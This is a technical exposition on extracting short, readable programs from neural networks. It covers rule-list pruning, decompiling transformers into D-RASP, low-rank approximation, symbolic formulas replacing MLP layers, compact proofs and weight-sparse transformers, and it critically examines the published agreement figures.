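The first six rows of the table adapt the choices that Miller and colleagues list for circuit tests. The remaining rows cover the measure they discuss and the problems specific to installed programs.

| What to report | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What the program replaces | An attention pattern, a head's whole output, an MLP layer |
| Where the change applies | Every component that reads the output, or one connection |
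| What deletion puts in its place | Zeros, a mean, a resampled value or noise, and the texts it came from |
| Token positions | All positions, or a stated subset |
| Starting point | A normal input with parts ablated, or an altered input with original values restored |
| What the tester ablates | The component or circuit itself, or everything outside it |
| Measure | Agreement, loss or logit gap, with the averaging order and the spread across inputs |
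| How the tester chose components | All of them, a random sample, or the best-fitting first |
| Training after installation | Which parameters changed, and the deletion result before and after |

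## Shortening an exact translation until it no longer matches

It is often easy to write a program that matches a network exactly by translating the network's arithmetic into code line by line, but the program is usually too long to read. Shortening it is harder, because removing a line may change some decisions. Measuring agreement with the network after each cut shows how short the program can get before it stops matching.

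### Dropping rules from a complete list

Lal and Mithal shortened exact translations produced by NN2Rules, their 2022 method for translating ReLU networks into rules. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of six and three units, on each of four yes-or-no tasks. An input gets "yes" if it satisfies any of the extracted rules and "no" otherwise. The full list agrees with the network on every input. Lal and Mithal then kept only the rules that apply to at least one training example and measured how often the shortened list agreed with the network on test data.

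| Task | Rules in the full list | Rules kept | Agreement | Agreement where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Use of contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Admission to a nursery school | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Acceptability of a car | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The share of rules dropped poorly predicts how many decisions change. On the income task, dropping 96% of the rules changed 0.8% of the decisions, because those rules cover combinations of features that nobody in the training data has, whereas dropping 10% of the rules on the car task changed 5.5% of the decisions.

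Dropping a rule can only turn a "yes" into a "no", so wherever the shorter list outputs "yes", the network does too. With only two possible outputs, the shorter list is right whenever it disagrees with the network on an input the network misclassifies. On the nursery task, the shorter list corrects about 47% of the network's errors. That helps someone who wants a good classifier, but it removes nearly half of the errors that someone debugging the network would want explained. On the contraception task, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 65.4% as agreement fell to 95.9%.

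The figure for the car network's errors is probably based on only 13 inputs, because three methods scored 53.8%, 46.2% and 38.5% on them, which match 7/13, 6/13 and 5/13. The 95% Wilson interval for 7 out of 13 runs from 29% to 77%.

Some of the rule list's length comes from the method rather than the network. NN2Rules always fixes the features in the same order, which makes the search faster but splits single rules into several. If every big tomato were ripe and colour came first in the order, the list would need one rule for big red tomatoes and another for big yellow ones. A better search could merge the two rules without changing any decision.

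### The four operations of D-RASP

A rule list suits inputs with a fixed set of features, but a transformer reads strings of varying length. Huang and colleagues therefore translate transformers into Decompiled RASP (D-RASP), a language in which one line acts on every position at once. A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold one-hot vectors for the token and the position, and computes everything else with four operations.

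The `select` operation scores pairs of positions. It takes a query variable $q$, a key variable $k$ and a matrix $A$, and computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = q_i^\top A\, k_j$$

If both variables are one-hot, the score is the entry of $A$ in the row for the query's token and the column for the key's token. If $A$ is the identity matrix, for example, the score is 1 when the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.

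The `aggregate` operation adds up the scores from any `select` lines, converts the totals into weights with a softmax, and uses those weights to average a variable over all positions up to the current one. With no `select` line, every position gets the same weight, so averaging `token` gives the share of each token in the string so far.

An element-wise operation applies a function to the variables at a single position, as an MLP layer does. Finally, `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to get logits. The program adds the logits from all its `project` lines and outputs the symbol with the highest total. In tasks where several symbols can legally come next, it checks each symbol's total separately.

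### Translating a transformer

Huang and colleagues prove that any transformer built like GPT-2 has a D-RASP program that computes the same outputs, provided that its layer normalisation is linear, meaning that it divides by a constant. The proof expands the network's arithmetic. If $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the one-hot vectors for the token and the position, the residual stream starts as $y_i = E t_i + P p_i$, and a head's query-key score becomes

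$$(Qy_i)^\top (Ky_j) = t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j$$

Each of the four terms is one `select` line. The matrix $E^\top Q^\top K E$ has a row and a column for every token, so a person can look up how strongly one token attends to another. The original matrices $Q$ and $K$ act on the stream's entries, which usually have no clear meaning.

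The head's output splits in the same way:

$$\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} V y_j = VE \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, t_j + VP \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, p_j$$

The two sums are `aggregate` lines. Later lines absorb the constant matrices $VE$ and $VP$, so the averages stay readable as shares of tokens and positions. An MLP's nonlinear function doesn't split this way, so it becomes an element-wise line whose output is still a vector of $d$ numbers.

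A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program with four `select` lines, two `aggregate` lines, one element-wise operation, five `project` lines and a line for the prediction. The number of lines depends on the number of layers and heads but not on $d$. Earlier translations of transformers into logic usually needed a separate formula for each entry of the stream.

Trained networks meet the constant-divisor condition only approximately, if at all. For a trained network, the theorem therefore gives an exact program for a slightly different network in which every divisor is constant, and that program must still be compared with the original network.

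### Why the length grows exponentially

Each variable in the translation represents one route through the network, such as "the token, averaged by head 2 of layer 1, then averaged by head 1 of layer 3". Every new layer extends all the existing routes. If $v$ variables enter a layer, each head takes $v^2$ `select` lines to compare every variable with every variable, and $v$ `aggregate` lines to average each variable.

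Huang and colleagues publish a short function for the total. The table shows this function applied to a network with four layers and four heads per layer.

| Layer | Variables in | `select` lines | `aggregate` lines | Element-wise lines | Variables out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 80 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

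Adding 20,000 `project` lines, a constant and the prediction gives 16,201,616 lines. Each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten and the number of `select` lines by 100, so almost 99% of the program consists of comparisons in the last layer. The program for a one-layer network with four heads has only 56 lines.

These totals assume that each MLP is split into a sum of smaller MLPs with one input each, which are easier to read but do not always match the original exactly. For example, no sum $f(x) + g(y)$ equals $xy$ for all inputs. Without splitting, the same function gives 38 lines for the one-layer network and 331,700 for the four-layer one. The exact translation is therefore much shorter than the published 16 million lines, but still far too long to read.

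### Removing lines

Huang and colleagues prune in two stages, so they never write out the full program. They first remove connections between whole components, because removing one eliminates every route that passes through it. They then expand the surviving connections into separate routes and prune again.

Each connection $e$ has a gate, a learned probability $\theta_e$ that the connection stays. If it goes, the component that reads it receives a constant vector instead, which is the same at every position. The training adjusts the gates and the constants together to minimise

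$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_{\text{pruned}}(x)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_e \theta_e$$

where $M(x)$ is the original model's output distribution. The KL term penalises changes to the predictions, and the sum penalises connections. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter program. To find out whether a connection matters, the training sometimes mixes its true signal with the constant in random proportions and measures how the divergence responds. The same run also learns a constant divisor for each normalisation step.

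Ablating a signal by replacing it with a learned constant does less damage than setting it to zero or to its mean, because the constant is trained to minimize the damage. A connection removed this way may still have carried a value the network depends on, as long as that value was the same on every input.

The remaining steps make the lines easier to read. Huang and colleagues try to replace each element-wise operation with a primitive from a library, such as "leave the vector unchanged" or "put a 1 at the largest entry and 0 elsewhere". They do the same for the matrices in `select` and `project`. The identity matrix becomes the condition `k==q`, and a shifted identity matrix becomes `k==q-1`, which selects the previous position. When no primitive preserves the outputs, they try to make the matrix sparse with whole-number entries, or inspect how a learned operation behaves on examples.

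A program passes if its match accuracy against the original network is at least 90% on random strings of up to 150 tokens. This threshold is much stricter on some tasks than on others. Naming the most frequent character takes one output, so a program can disagree with the network on one output in ten and still pass. Copying 50 tokens takes at least 50 outputs, all of which must match. If disagreements are independent, 90% match accuracy on that copying task requires about 99.8% agreement per output.

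### Counting, copying, sorting and matching brackets

For the most frequent character, the 56-line and 16,201,616-line translations both shrink to the three-line program described in the first section, which averages `token` with equal weights and passes the shares straight to the logits. The `select` lines disappear because equal weights need no comparisons. The program keeps one average even though the original networks have four and 16 heads. Several heads may have computed the same average, in which case the penalty on connections would favour keeping only one.

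The copying program handles strings in which no token repeats. Its network has two layers with one head each, and the full translation is 132 lines long by the length function. The shortened program uses only primitives. It stores the previous token at every position with `k==q-1`, then uses `k==q` to find the position whose stored token equals the current one, and outputs the token there. For example, when copying 14, 23, 6, 9, after outputting 23 it finds the position whose stored token is 23 and outputs the token there, which is 6. Separate settings for the separator produce the first token, and a constant favours the end marker when nothing else scores highly.

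If tokens can repeat, looking up one previous token is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues also trained networks to copy strings in which only pairs of neighbouring tokens are unique, and extracted two programs. One uses only `select` and `aggregate` operations, while the other has an element-wise operation that records sequences of three tokens.

The sorting program comes from a network with one layer and one head. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, it must output 4, 9, 10, 15 and an end marker. Its `select` matrix gives the highest score to numbers slightly larger than the current one, so after 9 most of the attention goes to 10. An element-wise operation sharpens the resulting weighted average until one number clearly stands out. After 15, no larger number remains, so attention spreads over the whole list, and the same operation turns the resulting average into the end marker.

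No primitive replaced either the matrix or the sharpening operation. Huang and colleagues describe the sharpening operation from its behaviour on twelve sample inputs, but the program still runs the learned function. The library has an operation that puts a 1 at the largest entry, but it probably fails here because it would pick some number from the spread-out average when the network ends the list. Their description is plausible, but testing it would require writing a function that does both jobs, installing it in the program and measuring match accuracy again.

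Another extracted program decides what may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep, with `a` for an opening bracket and `b` for a closing one. It averages `token` with equal weights, which gives shares rather than counts. The marker at the start of the string appears exactly once, so in a string of $n$ tokens its share is $1/n$, and the program can use that as its unit. It allows another opening bracket when

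$$\frac{\#a - \#b}{n} < 4 \cdot \frac{1}{n}$$

which is the same as having fewer than four brackets open. It allows a closing bracket when at least one is open, and the end of the string when none is. The whole program has four lines.

### Reading a curve of length against agreement

A single program gives one point on a graph of length against match accuracy. In *Decompiling Transformers*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues repeat the pruning with different values of $\lambda$ and keep the programs that no other program beats on both measures. These programs form the Pareto frontier, and readers can open each one on the project page.

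The table gives invented frontiers for two networks.

| Lines | Match accuracy, network A | Match accuracy, network B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 1% |
| 30 | 97% | 12% |
| 300 | 98% | 46% |
| 3,000 | 99% | 80% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 92% |

Each network has a program that reproduces more than 90% of its decisions. The published criterion sets no maximum length, so both networks would count as decompiled. But only A's program is short enough for anyone to read. B's curve climbs slowly because many lines each account for only a few decisions. Even A's program would grow from three lines to 300 if the pass mark rose from 90% to 98%.

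The short end of a curve should be compared with the agreement of a constant answer, which a program with almost no lines still gets. With no rules left, the NN2Rules lists output "no" for every input, so their curves start at the share of inputs for which the network outputs "no". At the long end, the curve should reach 100% if the full translation is exact. If it levels off at 93%, more lines won't help, and the missing 7% probably comes from the constant divisors or from splitting the MLPs.

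Each point on the curve proves that a program of that length and agreement exists. The empty area above the curve doesn't prove that no program exists there, because a better search might find a shorter one. The shortest program that passes was chosen by its score, so it needs testing on fresh inputs.

The vertical axis of the graphs shows match accuracy, which measures agreement with the model, not performance on the task. In a blog post on the work, Bakalova instead describes the extracted programs as retaining over 90% of the original model's performance.

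### Which networks they could shorten

Huang and colleagues count a network trained on strings of up to 50 tokens as generalising to longer strings if it gets at least 90% of strings of 101 to 150 tokens right. Earlier theory suggested that networks that generalise to longer strings should contain short RASP programs.

At least one network generalised on eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, and decompilation succeeded on those networks. It failed on the best networks for the other three tasks, which were copying strings with repeated tokens, deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s, and adding binary numbers. Across all 31 networks in the table of algorithmic results, including some saved partway through training, decompilation succeeded exactly when the network generalised. A copying network saved at step 1,400 was right on 99.9% of short strings but only 81.0% of the longest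 ones, and decompilation failed. The finished network from the same run was right on 99.1% of the longest strings, and decompilation succeeded.

The pattern was weaker for the formal languages, where the network must list every symbol that can legally come next. Fourteen of 17 networks generalised, and Huang and colleagues decompiled nine of those 14 and none of the other three.

Both sets of results mostly describe networks chosen because they generalised best among many settings. When Huang and colleagues retrained networks with ten random seeds for each algorithmic task, the networks that generalised were no longer exactly the ones that could be decompiled. Across the tasks, some networks generalised but weren't decompiled, and others were decompiled but didn't generalise. On copying with unique pairs, the two counts differed by three out of ten networks. On one task, writing out all the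 numbers between two given ones, only one network in ten generalised. Generalising to longer strings is therefore a good sign that a short program can be found, but it isn't a reliable test for an individual network.

### What a failed search can mean

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on networks that don't generalise to the networks themselves, which may rely on tangled heuristics that no short program can reproduce. But the method also failed on five formal-language networks that did generalise, so this inference needs care.

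One of them recognises brackets nested at most three deep. It scored 100.0% at every length, so a correct program would match it on essentially every test string. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the program for depth four gives such a program. Decompilation still failed, even though it succeeded for depths two, four and twelve. The search missed this short program because it covers only programs made from the network's own parts. This restriction makes a success more informative than matching outputs alone, but a failure can't rule out a short program that matches.

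Several things can stop the search:

- **The normalisation assumption.** Every failure in both tables of results occurred at this step. The network may compute something simple in a way that depends on a varying divisor.
- **The pruning.** Because the same runs learn the divisors and the gates, a failure at this step could also come from bad gates. The network for brackets nested twelve deep scored just under 90% at this stage and passed only after further pruning.
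- **The language.** One of the five failures is a language that C-RASP, a closely related dialect, cannot express according to earlier theory. A person can still define it in one line of ordinary notation.
- **The primitive library.** A missing primitive doesn't cause a failure under the published criterion, because the learned operation stays in the program. It leaves a program that passes but is harder to read.

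In a further test, Huang and colleagues kept the original normalisation and pruned connections between components. Most of the failed networks still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90%. This suggests that normalisation is not the only obstacle, although the test uses the same kind of pruning. In a second test, they retried six networks on short strings only. Three still failed, and making their normalisation linear left match accuracy near zero. These networks were almost always right on short strings, so any correct program would have matched them there. The failure again concerns how the networks compute their answers, not whether a short program could give the same ones.

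Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a short program when the normalisation isn't linear or the MLPs can't be split, but call this uncommon. In their conference slides, they describe linear normalisation as empirically true of networks that generalise. It didn't hold in five of the 14 formal-language networks that generalised (36%), which is too often to treat the method's failure to find a short program as evidence that none exists.

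Two extra runs would make a failure easier to interpret. Learning the constant divisors without removing any connections would separate the effect of normalisation from that of pruning. Running the method on networks that implement a known program would show how often it fails to find the program. Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into transformers, can supply such networks, but they would be an easy test because their parts are built to mirror the program.

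All of these networks are small, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short RASP program, but that parts of one might. They leave that question to future work.

### How much a line can hold

Counting lines works well when every line is a primitive, but it can miss most of a program's size when some lines contain learned matrices or functions. The sorting program, for example, contains a large matrix that has no short formula, so the program has to store the entries. The copying task uses the same 150 numbers, but the condition `k==q` specifies every entry of its equally large matrix.

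A single line can contain the whole solution. In one of the formal languages, a string consists of one or more a's, then b's, then c's, then d's, then e's. The extracted program looks up the current letter in a matrix that lists what may follow it: a or b after a, b or c after b, and so on to e or the end of the string after e. This matrix is readable at a glance. In one of the programs for copying strings with unique pairs, a single line produces a much larger variable, which stores sequences of three tokens and has an entry for every possible sequence. With 16 ordinary tokens, that is 4,096 entries at each position.

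Counting the rules in a rule list has a similar problem, since a rule with nine conditions counts the same as a rule with one. A fairer measure of a D-RASP program's size adds up its primitives, the non-zero entries in its learned matrices, and the weights in any element-wise operation that still runs a learned function. Reporting this total beside the number of lines shows whether pruning has simplified the computation or only packed it into fewer lines.

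## Why dense and high-rank components resist short rules

In Huang and colleagues' programs, the condition `k==q` specifies the whole copying matrix, while the sorting program has to store a matrix of the same size. A higher rank doesn't explain why the sorting matrix is harder to describe, because the copying matrix already has full rank.

### Rank, density and description length

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on. Its density is the share of its entries that are nonzero. Its description length is how much someone has to write down for another person to reproduce the matrix. These properties vary separately, as they do among some 150-by-150 matrices.

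| Matrix | Rank | Non-zero entries | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 where key and query are the same token (the identity matrix) | 150 | 150 | `k==q` |
| 1 where the key is at least as large as the query | 150 | 11,325 | `k>=q` |
| 1 everywhere | 1 | 22,500 | One constant |
| A column of random numbers times a row of random numbers | 1 | 22,500 | 300 numbers |
| Random numbers on the diagonal | 150 | 150 | 150 numbers |
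| Random numbers everywhere | 150 | 22,500 | 22,500 numbers |

A short description requires a simple pattern that determines many entries. The matrix for `k>=q` has full rank and more than half its entries are nonzero, yet one comparison describes it. A diagonal matrix of random numbers is almost all zeros, but it still takes 150 numbers to write down.

Irregular entries make a dense matrix long to describe, because each non-zero entry that follows no pattern needs its own number. High rank prevents us from shortening the description by factoring the matrix. An $n \times n$ matrix of rank $k$ is the product of an $n \times k$ matrix and a $k \times n$ matrix, so $2nk$ numbers can replace $n^2$. This saves many numbers when $k$ is small but none when $k$ is close to $n$.

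Low rank doesn't make a matrix readable, though. In GPT-2 small, each head's queries and keys have 64 numbers, so a head's table of token-to-token attention scores has rank at most 64. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that table has about 2.5 billion entries. Storing 64 query numbers and 64 key numbers per token takes only 6.4 million, about 390 times fewer. But those numbers have no fixed meaning of their own. For any invertible matrix $R$,

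$$(R^\top q)^\top (R^{-1} k) = q^\top k$$

so mixing the 64 query numbers in almost any way, and undoing the mixture in the keys, leaves every attention score the same. Someone who reads the factors one number at a time is reading an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

### What a low-rank approximation loses

When a matrix has high rank, the usual way to shorten it is to keep only its strongest directions. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of pieces of rank one:

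$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots + \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top$$

The $u_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the $v_i$. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how strong each piece is, and their squares add up to the matrix's squared size, the sum of its squared entries. Keeping the $k$ largest pieces gives a rank-$k$ approximation with the smallest possible total squared error, which equals the sum of the squared singular values left out.

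For example, suppose a component copies one of four tokens, and row $i$ of this matrix gives the logits when token $i$ comes in:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4&0&0&0\\ 0&3&0&0\\ 0&0&2&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 30. Cutting the matrix to rank 3 removes the smallest singular value and keeps 29/30 of that sum, or 96.7%. But the row for the fourth token now contains only zeros, so its four logits tie, and an arg max that returns the first of the tied outputs chooses token 1. The table shows how often the rank-3 matrix makes the same choice as the original when all four tokens are equally common, and when the fourth token appears 1% of the time and the others 33% each.

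| Rank | Squared size kept | Agreement, equally common tokens | Agreement, fourth token rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.7% | 75% | 99% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 50% | 66% |
| 1 | 53.3% | 25% | 33% |

The squared size depends only on the matrix, so it can't reflect how often each token occurs. A tester who sees 96.7% doesn't know whether the program will fail on a quarter of the inputs or on one in a hundred.

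The best approximation in squared error can also be far from the best one for decisions. This matrix has rank 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&-1&0\\ 0&1&0&-1\\ -1&0&1&0\\ 0&-1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest entry in every row of the matrix is on the diagonal, so the matrix copies all four tokens and agrees with the original on every input, but its squared error is 18 out of 30, far worse than that of the rank-3 cut. Each token corresponds to one of the four compass directions, and each entry is the inner product of two tokens' directions, which is highest for a token with itself. In exact arithmetic, the same arrangement works for any number of tokens on a circle, although with 50,257 tokens the margin would be less than one part in 100 million.

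A component can therefore copy tokens without containing anything like the identity matrix. The rule "copy the token" describes the decisions of both matrices above and is shorter than either.

### Cutting to rank 64 and training at rank 64

The difference between truncating a matrix and looking for another one that does the same job also appears in trained networks. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) uses lenses, which are tools for seeing what a language model would predict partway through its computation. A lens multiplies an internal vector by a learned matrix, called the translator, then applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix. Training adjusts the translator to bring the lens's predictions close to the model's final ones.

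In GPT-2 small, where the vectors have 768 entries, the translator is the identity matrix plus a learned change. The best rank-64 approximation of that change kept only 59% of its squared size, and substituting it for the full change raised the KL divergence from the model's predictions by 54% at the final layer. Pettyjohn and colleagues then trained a new translator whose change was limited to rank 64, and its divergence was within 7% of the unrestricted translator's. Unrestricted translators trained from different seeds differed by more than that, with divergences from 0.039 to 0.049.

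They explain the result by noting that the translator has to be accurate only on vectors the model produces, and only in ways that affect the output probabilities. Truncation keeps the original translator's largest directions whether or not they matter for this accuracy, while training can look for a different low-rank matrix. The compass matrix beats the rank-3 truncation for the same reason.

The result was worse away from the final layer. Averaged over 12 layers, the divergence was 0.600 for the rank-64 lens and 0.543 for the unrestricted lens, a difference of about 10%. The two lenses ranked the same token first at 70.3% of positions on average. Some of that disagreement probably isn't due to rank, because a rank-384 lens, which has as many learned weights as the unrestricted lens and a slightly lower divergence, agreed with it at only 79.3% of positions.

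The experiment restricted a lens, which is a probe added to the model, so it doesn't show that the model's own components would still work under the same restriction. A lens only has to predict the next token, whereas an attention head or MLP layer writes a vector that many later components use. Even at rank 64, the translator's change contains 98,304 learned numbers, so training made it smaller without turning it into rules.

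### Formulas in place of MLP layers

In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) looked for formulas that could replace the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model. Each MLP layer takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960, and outputs 1,536. That is far too many variables for PySR, the formula-search tool that Zhang and colleagues also used, so Tan and colleagues first reduced the number of variables.

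Principal component analysis (PCA) reduced the input to 32 directions and the output to 8. PCA keeps the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and discards the rest. It is the low-rank approximation described above, applied to recorded activations instead of weights. PySR then searched for eight formulas, one for each output direction, using 6,000 recorded examples.

Two controls make the result easier to interpret. In one, the original MLP still ran, but with the same reduction applied to its input and output. In the other, the model skipped the MLP. Tan and colleagues ranked the layers by how much replacing each one alone harmed performance, then replaced them in order, starting with the least harmful replacement. The table shows the rise in perplexity from a starting value of 10.79.

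| Layers replaced | Formulas | Original MLP with reduction | MLP skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

With one layer replaced, the formulas reduce performance no more than the reduction alone. Tan and colleagues conclude that the reduction causes most of the loss, and the results for up to three layers support this well. With more layers replaced, the comparison is harder to interpret because the formulas do better than the MLP they were fitted to, and from seven layers on, the reduced MLP does worse than no MLP at all. Simple formulas may give less extreme outputs when earlier replacements produce unusual inputs, but the experiment doesn't test this.

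The formulas look less effective when compared with skipping the layer. Skipping the easiest layer raises perplexity by 0.565, and using the formulas instead reduces that increase by 0.121, or about 21%. Part of this reduction may come from the layer's average output. PCA subtracts that average and reconstruction adds it back, while skipping the layer leaves it out. Mean ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its average, would show how much the average contributes. Tan and colleagues also describe skipping as replacing the MLP with an identity function. If the MLP returned its own input, the layer would still add that input to the residual stream, so true deletion could give a different figure.

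The formulas themselves also worked poorly in some layers. In the second layer, the reduction alone raised perplexity by 4.8, while the formulas raised it by 1,981.7. In the first layer, both increases were large, at 89.6 and 106.7. Friedman and colleagues found attention features harder to describe in later layers of GPT-2 small, so which layers are difficult may depend on the kind of component.

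The eight formulas are not a readable account of a layer either. They are short because they exclude the 61,440 weights in the two reductions. Each of their 32 variables is a weighted sum of 1,536 entries.

### A short program without a short proof

Even when a short program nearly always matches a network, checking why it matches can take a long time. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied this in transformers with one attention head, no MLP and no layer normalisation. They trained 151 of these networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The program `max` is always right, so a network's accuracy is also its top-1 agreement with `max`.

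The networks work by attending to large numbers and copying them. The table of attention scores is very close to rank one. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13. The head attends from the last number in the list, but the score hardly depends on that number. It rises steadily with the number the head attends to, and each increase of one in that number multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4. If a list contained only 49 and 50, once each, they would get about 23% and 77% of the weight.

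Copying is harder to account for. The table that turns an attended number into logits is 64 by 64, but the network's vectors have only 32 entries, so the table's rank is at most 32. A table of that rank can't be close to a multiple of the identity matrix in every entry. Yet for numbers from about 7 upwards, the largest entry in each row is on the diagonal. The network copies 64 numbers through 32 dimensions, as the compass matrix copies four tokens through two. Gross and colleagues found no way to check this with less computation than multiplying out the matrices.

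Each of the 102 proof strategies computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A strategy simplifies the network according to an explanation of how it works, then assumes that everything the explanation leaves out takes the values that reduce accuracy most, so a better explanation leaves less to assume. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. The table shows some of the results.

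| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group those inputs and assume the worst within each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores at low rank | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the approximation error | 4 million | 28.4% |
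| Approximate the route that bypasses the head, with the cruder limit | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Because of a property of these networks, it is enough to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers. For example, the network is right on 9, 4, 30, 7 if it is right on lists that keep the largest number, 30, and the last, 7, in place and fill the other positions using only 30, 7 and one of the remaining numbers, such as 9, 9, 30, 7. Checking only these lists loses less than five percentage points and cuts the work by a factor of about four million.

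The route that bypasses the head carries the last number straight to the output. It contributes almost nothing to the networks' answers, and approximating it causes little error in practice. But the proof must cover the worst case, and a crude bound on the error is too loose to preserve the guarantee.

Such errors grow quickly when matrices multiply. Attention scores come from multiplying four matrices: the token embeddings (used twice), the query matrix and the key matrix. Suppose a rank-one approximation of each matrix leaves an error of size $\epsilon$ in every entry. Each entry in the product of the four error matrices is then a sum over three indices with 32 values each, or 32,768 terms of size $\epsilon^4$. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and the sum is typically about $181\,\epsilon^4$, but if every sign is the same, it is $32{,}768\,\epsilon^4$. A proof that doesn't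 account for the signs has to use the larger figure. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, their upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the resulting guarantee useless.

They call this "compounding structureless noise" and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't add up. Some networks would then have a short matching program but no short proof that it matches. They suggest replacing worst-case limits with estimates of the typical case, which would give up the guarantee. Across their 151 networks, guarantees that relied on a rank-one approximation were tighter when the score table was closer to rank one. In the clearest case, how much larger the largest singular value was than the second explained about 41% of the variation in tightness. So the quality of the explanation matters, but all the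 evidence comes from one toy task and one very simple architecture.

### Living with the remainder

When part of a network won't shorten, the program can keep it as a numerical table. Write the component's matrix as

$$M = M_{\text{rule}} + M_{\text{rest}}$$

where $M_{\text{rule}}$ follows from a short condition and the program stores $M_{\text{rest}}$ as numbers. The decisions stay exactly the same, apart from rounding, but part of the program is unreadable. Running the program without the table and counting the decisions that change shows how much of its behaviour the rule explains. Sometimes a few exceptions are enough. The rank-3 copy of the four-token matrix needs only one extra rule, "if the token is 4, output 4", to match on every input.

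Another option is to restrict the declared domain. The largest-number networks copy unreliably below about 7, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million possible inputs consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, so excluding them removes just 0.014% of the domain. The loss is much greater if the excluded inputs are the ones that matter. A narrow domain also doesn't guarantee a small program: Somani's bracket circuit had a narrow domain but included all 144 heads.

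Tan and colleagues fitted formulas that only had to match a network near a single input. These formulas did much better than linear approximations fitted at the same inputs. But for a network that predicts California house prices, the formulas' weighted explained variance on nearby points was 0.81 and 0.21 at two of the five sampled inputs and slightly below zero at the other three. At those three, a constant would have done better than the formula.

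A program can also abstain and pass the input to the original model. If its logit errors never exceed $\epsilon$, it can apply the margin bound to its own logits and answer only when the top two are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, without running the model. This rule can make the program abstain even when its answer would be right. In the four-token example at rank 3, the largest logit error is 1, so the program would answer only for tokens 1 and 2, where the top logit leads by 4 and 3. It would abstain on token 3, where its answer is right but the lead is exactly 2.

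Abstaining avoids wrong answers but leaves the hard inputs unexplained and still requires storing and running the full model. It also makes agreement easy to inflate. If a program answers 90% of inputs, agrees with the model on 99% of those, and leaves the rest to the model, the two together reproduce 99.1% of the model's decisions. If the program always abstains, the combined figure is 100%. The figures to report are therefore the share of inputs the program answers and its agreement with the model on that share.

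### Training a model with few connections

The remaining option is to train a different model that has less to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style networks on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. They started with full matrices and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

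They then tested 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that still reached a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right continuation) with everything else fixed at its average value. The circuits in sparse networks had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense networks with the same overall loss.

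The quote circuit has nine connections and can be written as about one line of code. Two units in the first MLP layer respond to an opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote, while the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first unit as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening quote and copies its type.

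A second circuit decides whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average exceeds a fixed threshold. If this description is right, the network should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two opening brackets make up 10% of 20 tokens but only 2% of 100. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should also make it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Gao and colleagues confirmed both failures in the full network, and found that dense networks of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted avoids the first mistake by comparing one share with another, so the length cancels out.

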